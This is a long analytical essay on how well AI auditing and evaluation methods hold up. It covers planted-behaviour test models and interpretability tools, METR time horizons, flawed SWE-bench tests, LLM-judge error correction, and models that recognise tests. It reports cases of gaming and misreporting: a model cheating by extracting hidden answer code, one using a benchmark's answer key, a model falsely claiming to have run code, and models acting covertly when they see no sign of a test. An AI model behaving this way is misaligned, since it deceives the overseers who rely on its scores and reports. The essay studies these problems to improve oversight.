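AuditBench varied the training, but some of its models may also have shown their behaviour more strongly than others, which would make it easier to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of training from the effect of behaviour strength. They trained 61 models to have one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted each until the models showed a given behaviour about equally often. They also excluded from their main results a group of models whose ordinary answers revealed the behaviour.

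They then applied four tools that examine a model's internal activity, including the *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. In most comparisons, results differed substantially between the easiest and hardest models to read, although both showed the same behaviour equally often. The ranking of training methods by how hard their models were to read also varied with the behaviour and the tool, so a tool that worked on the "hard" method could not be assumed to do at least as well on the rest.

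One method of planting behaviours had fairly consistent results. The researchers worked the behaviour into the data for one stage of the model's normal training, which is closer to how a real unwanted behaviour might arise than adding it to a finished model. These models were almost always the hardest or second hardest to read, both for oracles and for a tool that amplifies the changes made by training. The oracles identified the behaviour in them only 10.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 41.1 per cent for all the directly trained models.

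Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by having a fresh model of a different type imitate one that already had the behaviour. On imitators of the directly trained models, the oracles' success rate fell to 16.3 per cent. The researchers suggest that the usual training texts have an unnatural style that leaves a mark on the model. An imitator doesn't pick up this mark because it learns the behaviour from another model's ordinary-sounding answers. If they are right, tools have been getting credit for detecting the style of the training texts. In this study, the usual test models therefore mostly bias the results in the tools' favour, because they are easier to read than the more realistic ones.

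These differences don't seem to be due to chance in the training. When the researchers retrained one set of models on the same data in a different order, the results hardly changed. However, they only had the resources to do this for the cake behaviour, which the tools seldom detected. Their models were also very small, with about a billion adjustable numbers each, and nobody knows whether the differences would be as large in a model like the company's.

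If the training method matters this much, the number of methods tested may matter more than the number of models. The method isn't the only factor, since tools found some behaviours and missed others among models trained in the same way. If it were, the company's five successes would count as only one case, and AuditBench's 56 models as only four.

### Test models damaged by their training

A test model can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, point out that planting a behaviour often damages a model's other abilities. The models in one published set used a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car, and had been trained to answer only "yes" or "no". When an auditor asked one of them to explain a decision, it gave no reasons. Asking for reasons was bound to fail on this model, though it would be a sensible way to audit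 a normal one.

Wang and colleagues reexamined 19 of the models from the Lottery study with the *logit lens*, a tool that translates a model's activity partway through its calculation into the words the model seems about to produce. The tool revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general abilities. Its success correlated with their scores on a test of general knowledge (0.76) and with the quality of their conversation (0.61). A company that tried the logit lens on a model whose general abilities were badly damaged might therefore reject a tool that would have worked on a model with those abilities intact.

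With only 19 models, a correlation of 0.76 is compatible with a true value of roughly 0.45 to 0.9. The real uncertainty is larger because the models share just three behaviours. Wang and colleagues also stress that the correlation does not establish a cause. Perhaps the training methods that do the least damage also plant a behaviour in a form that the logit lens can detect.

Results were less consistent on their own test models, which they trained to answer medical questions with a bias about the patient's sex, age or race. For the racial bias, a refined version of the logit lens revealed more in models with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). For the bias about sex, it revealed less in models that conversed better (−0.40). So damage to a model's abilities can make a tool look better or worse, depending on the behaviour. An auditor also did much better on models that mentioned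 the bias when they reasoned aloud, which suggests that some planted behaviours are easy to find simply because they appear in the model's reasoning.

Training can leave a more obvious clue than lost abilities. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a June 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, examined versions of the AuditBench models built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The documents used to plant their behaviours described a fictional AI system made by a fictional laboratory. In 15.2 per cent of 18,584 answers, the models mentioned the system or the laboratory without having been told about either. In a sample of these answers, 41 per cent had no connection to the prompt, and about half of that group described the hidden behaviour as if it were an established fact. That is about 3 per cent of all answers, so an auditor who read 100 of them would expect to find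 the hidden behaviour described in about three.

One of AuditBench's creators replied that the team had made little use of the Qwen versions and based its main results on the Llama ones. Another reader thought the rest of the note's evidence for damage was weak, since a model trained to flatter people or write poetically can be expected to follow some instructions less well. Both replies seem fair, but they don't remove the problem of leaked training data. A group of independent researchers commented that a tool designed to expose such leaks helped an auditor find 73 per cent of the behaviours in AuditBench, more than any tool in the original study. They had not yet published this result. If it holds up, the best tool on AuditBench beats the others in much the same way as the search for simple triggers did on TrojAI.

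The planted behaviour may also be too faint to count as present. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 Qwen versions of the AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed their documented behaviour. Without this check, an auditor who correctly found nothing in one of the other six would have been marked as missing a behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues checked their Llama versions and found that each showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model.

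So neither a success nor a failure on one test model is easy to interpret. If the tool succeeds, the company doesn't know whether the tool detected the behaviour or some trace of how the testers had planted it. If it fails, the tool may be weak, the model may be damaged, or the behaviour may never have taken hold. Testing a second model made in the same way probably wouldn't resolve this uncertainty.

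### Behaviours that nobody planted

Testing tools on behaviours that arose by themselves is another way to find out whether success on planted behaviours carries over. To obtain known answers for such behaviours, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent search a model's responses to ordinary requests for anything unexpected, then edit the request to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 explained a short program and, in 26 of 30 responses, gave the wrong range for the random numbers the program produced. When the agent renamed two quantities from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the names had evidently misled the model.

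Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes it could also use one of three tools that read the studied model's internal activity, including activation oracles and sparse autoencoders. All three types of tool had helped auditors in earlier games with planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here. This held for both models studied and for predictor models from three companies.

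The researchers think that planted behaviours are easier to audit because they stand out. If testers have trained a model to keep a particular word secret, an auditor can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. The cause of Gemma's mistake, however, was visible in the request. The tools usually reported both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool, which describes a model's activity in ordinary sentences, stated the connection for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

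This result is a strong warning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of planting a behaviour, because the tasks also differed. An auditor in a game has to discover what is wrong with a model, whereas the predictor in this experiment already knew the behaviour and had to judge a suggested cause. The predictor could also read the whole conversation, so the tools may have had little to add. A cleaner comparison would give auditors the same task on planted and natural behaviours.

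Kane and colleagues came closer to this with a different method. They train a model further on blatant examples of a behaviour they suspect it has, but allow only a small part of the model to change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more readily than one that doesn't. They tried this on five models with planted behaviours and five matched models without them. Ten ways of prompting the models to reveal the behaviours had failed to tell the two groups apart. The new method distinguished the models in all five pairs, and also distinguished the seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen model.

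They then tested the method on two behaviours that had not been planted. Gemma 3 tends to express distress after several rounds of conversation, while two comparable models do not, and the method distinguished Gemma 3 from the other two. A recent Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. After training that could change only 5 per cent of the adjustable parameters, it made such claims 64 per cent as strongly as after full training. The figure was zero for lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had not found in this model.

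Two natural behaviours are very few, but they test the method on behaviours that nobody added by fine-tuning, which more planted ones could not do. The auditor still has to guess which behaviour to look for. The best share of the model to leave free to change also varied between experiments, and the difference disappeared when the share was too large or too small. An auditor of a new model can't see which share works best, because that requires already knowing the answer. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

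### The case for better test models

Most of these researchers conclude that testers need better test models. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made by several methods, including imitators, which take few resources to make and are hard to interpret. They also want testers to report how strongly each model shows its behaviour, so that nobody mistakes a faint behaviour for a well-hidden one. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a test model can still converse, reason and answer general questions. If it has lost too much of these abilities, testers can partly undo the training that planted the behaviour. For one of their medical models, undoing a fifth of the change left the bias as strong as before, but undoing two-fifths weakened it too much.

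Test models may not always need to be as realistic as possible. Arcadia Alignment distinguishes natural test models, which help researchers understand how a behaviour arises, from severe ones, which are close to the worst case. A tool that succeeds on a severe model has passed a harder test, but failure there may be weak evidence of how the tool would perform on ordinary models. The worst case for one tool may also be easy for another.

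"Realistic" is also hard to define. Wang and colleagues measure it mainly by how closely a test model resembles the same model before anyone planted the behaviour. This is a good way to find accidental damage, but a model that acquired a serious fault over months of ordinary training may differ from a healthy one in ways that nobody has thought to copy. Wang and colleagues also accept that if developers train test models to score well on these measures, the scores may stop reflecting realism. Sheshadri and colleagues do not claim to know which type of training best represents future models, and advise testing tools on many types.

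That seems the best advice available, and it is more useful for rejecting tools than for approving them. If a tool fails on several undamaged models whose behaviours the testers have confirmed, the company has good reason not to rely on it. If the tool succeeds on all of them, the company can rule out many explanations that five models of one type left open, such as that the tool detects only one style of training text. But the company still doesn't know whether any fault in the new model resembles one of the planted ones.

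Adding natural behaviours to the tests would help with this, but would introduce another bias. Testers can use only natural behaviours that somebody has already found, and these will be the ones that were easiest to find. Anyone who talks to Gemma for long enough will see its distress. A model that deletes records only after hours of working alone, or only when it detects no sign of a test, is much less likely to be included, though the company most needs a reliable tool for this kind of model.

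## Evaluation methods applied to capabilities beyond the tested range

An evaluation method can become less accurate when a model gains a new ability, even if the method stays the same. The model may be better than the hardest test cases can measure. Mistakes in the test cases, which hardly mattered while models failed most of them, may come to cause most of the remaining failures. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. AI evaluators encountered all of these problems in 2026 with some of the field's most widely used tests.

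### Where a time horizon stops being reliable

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the measure for which METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, is best known. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. That figure is the skilled person's time, not o3's, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

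METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The probability that the model completes a task of length *t* is

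1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the probability is one half, so *h* is the horizon.

The estimate is stable if plenty of tasks fall on both sides of *h*. Suppose a model completes 75 per cent of one-hour tasks and 25 per cent of four-hour tasks. The curve then crosses 50 per cent at two hours. Changing the result on four-hour tasks by five percentage points would move the horizon by less than a tenth.

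Now suppose a better model completes 90 per cent of one-hour tasks and 75 per cent of eight-hour tasks, and the suite has nothing longer. The curve crosses 50 per cent at 64 hours, so the model's horizon is far longer than any task it attempted. If it had completed 70 per cent of the eight-hour tasks, the horizon would be about 30 hours, and if it had completed 80 per cent, about 280. These small differences in results change the horizon so much because the curve is extended far past the last data point.

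Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite would take a person 16 hours or more. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even if a model completed all five tasks, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 45 per cent, barely enough to show that its time horizon is longer than those tasks.

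Running each task six times adds little evidence, because a model often gets the same result every time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on about another third. Thirty runs on five tasks therefore provide much less evidence than 30 independent results would.

### Whether cheating counts as success

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had run with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with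 such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Each way of scoring the runs in which the model cheated relies on an assumption that can't be checked against the data. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have completed the task honestly, or that a model that won't deserves no credit. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving those runs out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most for the estimate, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

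METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones at software and research. That was probably the best available judgment, but OpenAI had supplied the other scores, and an argument from the trend would give the same answer about a model that had broken away from it. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

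METR has since relied on other kinds of task as well. In September, METR (2026) used five tasks to help judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One was a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and another used a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a wider update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

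*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review* on METR's time horizon update, which includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially. But METR also found two weaknesses that adding longer programming tasks would not have revealed. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

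### Whether an hour is always the same size

A scale is easier to extend if its units mean the same thing throughout. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, but elsewhere the usual assumption was nearly right. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If there is another range beyond 16 hours where difficulty hardly rises, a small improvement in a model could multiply its horizon, and evaluators could not detect this with the present tasks.

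The human times are uncertain too. In a LessWrong analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even if only a few people attempted it. METR's average also ignores people who failed, and accounting for their attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by about as much as people's times differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

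The doubling time of the horizons is much more reliable, because it changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out when we compare one model with another. However, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, their times would make those tasks look too short, and the error would be larger for longer tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

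A horizon may also be a poor guide to other work of the same length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete 46 per cent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. This suggests a horizon of less than about three hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The writer Ramez Naam concludes from such figures, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in real research.

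Part of this gap may arise because OpenAI and METR measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a task, whom it likens to a new employee or a freelancer. If a job takes an OpenAI researcher three hours but would take a newcomer ten, it counts as three hours on OpenAI's scale and ten on METR's. But this can't be the whole explanation, because METR has found that models do much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when it is scored by automatic tests. Naam therefore seems right that a horizon measured on neatly defined software tasks does not carry over directly to a research department.

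### When the tests make more mistakes than the model

Errors in a test can stay the same while their effect on the results grows. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix for each, and automatic tests check whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these (about 82) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that the problem never mentions.

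These 82 problems are about 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that scores 30 per cent fails 350 problems, so the flawed tests can explain less than a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80 per cent fails only 100, and the flawed tests might explain 82 of them. Researchers could therefore learn a lot about what the weaker model can't do from its failures, but most of the stronger model's failures may be due to flawed tests.

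A model can score above 84 per cent only by passing some of the flawed tests. It might do this because its fix happens to take the form the test requires, or because it has memorized the original fix. The audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memorization rather than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

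The 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the other 362 problems, because the auditors deliberately chose to audit problems that models often failed. This choice also made it hard to find the opposite flaw, tests that accept bad fixes. Such tests produce passes, so most problems with them would have been outside the audit.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

If evaluators know how often a grader is wrong, they can correct for its errors. Suppose a language model judges other models' answers, passing a share *s* of the good ones (its sensitivity) and failing a share *c* of the bad ones (its specificity). If a share *p* of the answers are good, the judge passes those it recognises plus some of the bad ones:

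*q* = *sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives the corrected rate:

*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

In 1978, the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 50 per cent of the answers, the correction gives a true rate of 0.3/0.7, or about 43 per cent.

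But the developers measured those error rates on earlier tasks. Suppose that bad answers to the new task are more convincing, so the judge's specificity falls to 0.6. The same pass rate of 50 per cent then implies that 0.1/0.5, or 20 per cent, of the answers are good. If the developers keep using the old specificity, they will report more than twice the true rate. At a specificity of 0.5 the formula gives a rate of zero, and below that it gives a negative rate, which suggests that at least one of the assumed figures is wrong.

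A less accurate judge can also make the answers look better. If 43 per cent of the answers are good on both the old and the new task, the fall in specificity raises the pass rate from 50 to 61 per cent. The developers might report an improvement of 11 percentage points even though the answers were no better.

The correction is uncertain even when nothing has changed. If the developers estimated the specificity from 50 bad answers, of which the judge failed 40, the 95 per cent interval for the specificity runs from about 0.69 to 0.91. The corrected rate could then range from about 32 to 51 per cent, even if they know the sensitivity exactly and the judge grades a million new answers.

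There is evidence that judges' error rates change with the type of case. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. As a check, they also gave it pairs in which both transcripts were real, and it was more likely to label a conversation with harmful requests as the test than an ordinary coding session. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias, so a correction worked out for one judge may not suit another. When rating single transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes labelled real coding sessions as tests with high confidence.

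This judge would therefore seem more accurate when validated on routine coding sessions than on conversations with harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues studied only one kind of judgment, so a developer can't use their results to predict how much the specificity of a different judge will fall. The developer has to measure that judge's specificity on answers to the new task.

### Models that recognise tests

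AI models may behave differently when they are being tested, and their ability to recognise a test can improve along with the abilities it is meant to measure. In March 2026 Anthropic published a report on how its model Claude Opus 4.6 had behaved on BrowseComp, a test of web research. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model inferred from the unusually specific questions that it was probably in a benchmark. It then identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it, whereas a model too weak to find the key would have had to answer the questions without it.

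A model may recognise a test without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic used a tool called a natural language autoencoder to look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. The tool found them in about 26 per cent of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Some of this difference may arise because the tool raises more false alarms about programming than about ordinary chat, so it would be fairer to compare the tests with real programming sessions.

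Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, are better evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. Training against covert behaviour had also made the model more aware of its situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from the model getting better at noticing tests.

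Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* as

*ED* = *P*_T − *P*_D,

where *P*_T is how often a behaviour occurs in test-like conditions and *P*_D is how often it occurs in conditions like ordinary use. Suppose a test finds that a model schemes 5 per cent of the time, and the developer will accept up to 10 per cent. If other evidence suggests that the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25 per cent, and the model fails the standard that it seemed to meet.

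They also prove that an average over both conditions can't reveal the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. For example, one model might behave well in every test and never in ordinary use, while another behaves well half the time in both. With equal numbers of cases from each condition, both models score 50 per cent. An evaluator who uses only test-like cases has even less information, because the first model then gets a perfect score.

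Some conclusions hold even if the differential between behaviour in tests and in ordinary situations is large. If a model deletes records in a test, then it can delete records, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim that it rarely does so is much weaker, because it might delete them more often when it sees no sign of a test. Evaluators need comparable ordinary situations to measure the differential, but some tasks, such as competitive benchmarks, exist only as tests. They must also score both conditions in the same way, because a judge that is suspicious of anything resembling a test could create a differential even if the model behaved the same in both.

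Validating a tool on models with planted behaviours, such as those in AuditBench, doesn't show that the tool would catch a model that stops misbehaving under observation. A model trained to flatter users, for example, will probably do so whether or not it recognises a test.

### Making audits more realistic

The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to recognise, which was the main aim of Kissane and colleagues. They used Petri, an AI agent that audits another model by inventing a situation and playing the user. Petri normally has to invent the instructions, software tools and program files too, which can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Kissane and colleagues gave Petri a library of real examples to use or adapt.

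Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the realism of each audit transcript by comparing it with transcripts from the first author's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In each pair, it had to pick which one was the test. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which it picked wrongly, which would be about 50 per cent if it could not tell them apart. Over 50 audits, ten in each of five scenarios, the real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent.

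In every scenario, the model had to fix a program that could not pass one of its tests, and Petri told it not to change the tests. The experiment tested whether the model would cheat more often in more realistic situations. Sonnet 4.5, also the model under audit, did not cheat significantly more or less. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more, but the uncertainty was large.

This could mean that recognising the audits made little difference to Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, or that the audits were still too easy to recognise for a difference to appear, since the judge detected the improved ones about two-thirds of the time. As Kissane and colleagues note, a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is not being tested. The win rate also doesn't measure what the audited model believed, because the judge could compare two transcripts and knew that one was a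 test, whereas the audited model saw only its own situation.

Real materials helped much less when the scenario was suspicious. In another audit, the model learned that it would soon be shut down and had a chance to prevent this. With real materials, the win rate was close to zero. Making the scenario more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding the real materials to the new version raised it only to 19.3 per cent. Situations in which a model could do serious harm are rare in ordinary use, so they look like tests however realistic the program files are. The evaluation is therefore hardest to disguise where a wrong "absent" result would do the most harm.

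### Predicting performance on unfamiliar tasks

Some methods seem to extend to new tasks. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* describes ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which the company's researchers and others developed to predict how models will do on tasks they have not yet attempted. ADeLe compares what each task demands with what the model can do, instead of giving the model one score per benchmark.

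The researchers defined 18 scales, which cover abilities such as attention and reasoning, areas of knowledge, and other features such as how common a task is on the internet. A language model uses a written guide to rate each task from 0 to 5 on every scale. A simple mathematics question might get 1 for formal knowledge, while one that needs advanced expertise might get 5. The researchers collected 16,000 examples from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and measured how the success rates of 15 models fell as the ratings on each scale rose. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. This is similar to a time horizon, but it uses difficulty instead of the time a human would need.

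ADeLe predicts a model's result on an unfamiliar task by rating the task's demands and comparing them with the model's abilities. Microsoft reports that ADeLe was about 88 per cent accurate in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would succeed, which was better than traditional methods. This is evidence that a task can be unfamiliar as a whole and still have familiar demands. Two subjects that look very different may require the same level of reasoning, in which case a model's results on one help predict its results on the other.

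The 88 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model succeeds. If it succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks, someone who always predicts success will be right 80 per cent of the time. The figure is also an average, so good predictions about easy tasks could hide poor ones about hard tasks.

ADeLe can also show when a benchmark covers too narrow a range. TimeQA, which tests reasoning about time, contains only questions of medium difficulty, so its scores are of little use for predicting performance on very hard ones. A benchmark based on a civil service examination was meant to test logical reasoning but also required specialised knowledge, so a model might fail it for lack of that knowledge and still reason well about a subject it knows.

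But a model can exceed ADeLe's range, just as it can exceed METR's. If it completes nearly every task at level 5, nobody can tell from these tasks at what level its success rate would fall to 50 per cent. A new ability might also depend on something that none of the 18 scales describes. For example, working alone for hours may require a model to notice its early mistakes before they spoil later work. If the guide doesn't cover this, two tasks can have identical ratings and very different success rates.

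### Extending a scale by overlap

Astronomers have long measured distances beyond the range of their first method. They find the distances of nearby stars from how much the stars appear to shift as the Earth orbits the sun. These stars help calibrate Cepheids, pulsating stars whose rhythm reveals their true brightness and which are visible much further away. Cepheids then help calibrate exploding stars that are visible across much of the universe. At each step, the new method has to work on some objects whose distances astronomers already know from the old one.

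Evaluators can connect two suites of tests by running some models on both. Suppose a model's ability minus a task's difficulty equals the natural logarithm of the model's odds of success. On an old suite, models A and B have abilities of 1 and 2. On a new, harder suite with its own zero point, their abilities are −1 and 0. Both are 2 lower on the new scale, so evaluators must add 2 to convert abilities from the new scale to the old one. Model C completes every task in the old suite, so its ability can't be determined from that suite. Its ability on the new suite is 1.5, which converts to 3.5 on the old scale.

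Scoring more than one model on both suites also tests whether the suites measure the same thing, which a single shared model can't do. If model A's scores implied adding 2 to convert between the suites, model B's implied adding 4, and chance could not explain the difference, a single conversion would be wrong. Errors also build up when evaluators extend a scale several times. Four conversions that are each typically off by 0.3 produce a total error that is typically about 0.6 if the errors are independent, but 1.2 if they all go in the same direction.

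METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 of its 33 earlier models (METR, 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. This is good evidence that the two suites measure much the same thing over the range of those 14 models. It is weaker evidence about more capable models, because the old suite could already measure all 14.

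An overlap can also mislead if the shared cases differ from those further away. In 1952 the astronomer Walter Baade announced that there are two types of Cepheid, one much brighter than the other. Astronomers had treated the bright Cepheids in the Andromeda galaxy as the fainter type, and correcting this roughly doubled their estimate of the galaxy's distance. More measurements of the fainter type could not have revealed the mistake.

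Evaluators therefore also need fresh anchor cases, new validation cases from the range they want to reach. The model that completed 75 per cent of eight-hour tasks could have a horizon anywhere from 30 to 280 hours if that result was wrong by five points. If METR also found that the model completes 40 per cent of a set of 128-hour tasks, a curve through the two results would put the horizon at about 61 hours, and the same five-point errors in the eight-hour result would move it only between 52 and 68.

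Measuring how long people take on very long tasks requires a lot of labor. If three people each attempted 20 tasks of 128 hours, they would need 7,680 hours, or about four years of one person's full-time work. Where METR lacks reliable human times, it already uses experts' estimates or the times from quality checks. An estimate requires much less labor, but an expert who has never seen anyone do such a task may be badly wrong about how long it takes.

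Collecting new anchors (answers of known quality) for a judge takes less work. If developers collect 50 answers to the new task that experts know to be bad, and the judge fails only 30 of them, the 95 per cent interval for its specificity runs from about 0.46 to 0.74, which excludes the old value of 0.8. With an observed pass rate of 50 per cent and a sensitivity of 0.9, the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 37 per cent, so the developers know the old correction is wrong but don't yet know the right one. They should also measure the sensitivity again, which requires a set of good answers.

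The company could extend the auditing tool's tested range step by step by planting behaviours in models that work alone for ten minutes, then an hour, then several hours, and running the tool on all of them. If the tool finds nearly all the behaviours in short jobs but fewer as the jobs get longer, the company will know roughly where to stop trusting it. If the detection rate stays high throughout, job length alone is less likely to make the tool miss a behaviour in the new model. But if all the test models misbehave whether or not they recognise a test, the results won't show whether the tool can catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises one.

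## How much trust a decision may place in a thinly validated method

Someone can doubt a method and still act on its result. A woman who thinks her smoke alarm usually goes off because of toast will still get up to look, because checking is easy and a fire could kill her. She might also refuse to hang from a rope she is almost sure is sound. Her beliefs should depend on the evidence, but in deciding how to act she should also consider what she could lose. The company has to judge how probable it is that its new model has a hidden behaviour, and then decide whether that probability is low enough to release the model.

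### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that how strong the evidence must be before a scientist accepts a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Nobody ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. People should demand much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

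The philosopher Carl Hempel gave the name *inductive risk* to the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* extends the idea to earlier stages of research, including the decision to treat a method as reliable. Its main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. The last time, seven pathologists could not agree and settled the classification by majority vote.

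In the rat study of dioxin, a pathologist who calls every borderline liver growth harmless will make dioxin look safer, and one who calls them all cancerous will make it look more dangerous. Regulators relied heavily on the study, and the state of Maine relaxed its rules after the last count. The pathologists could not be fully blind to the doses, because the livers of the most heavily dosed rats showed other damage. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider which mistake would be worse.

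### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, but should report how probable they are and let others decide what to do. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The hypothesis that the whole batch is safe doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and the same probability might be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children. If the laboratory accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all, it will mislead either the doctor or the vet. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because that standard is wrong for every less serious use.

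Rudner had anticipated this objection. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 per cent. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but he listed Rudner's point among the difficulties that might prove fatal to his own view. He also admitted that textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability to them.

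Douglas instead replies that scientists are responsible for the foreseeable effects of their mistakes because people treat what they say as authoritative. Douglas adds that by the time anyone calculates a probability, scientists have already made risky choices, such as how to classify a borderline growth, that the people who use the probability never hear about. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas and Rudner's other defenders have neither refuted Jeffrey nor answered Isaac Levi's objection that the argument confuses decisions about what to do with decisions about what to believe. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by considering the form in which they must communicate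 their results.

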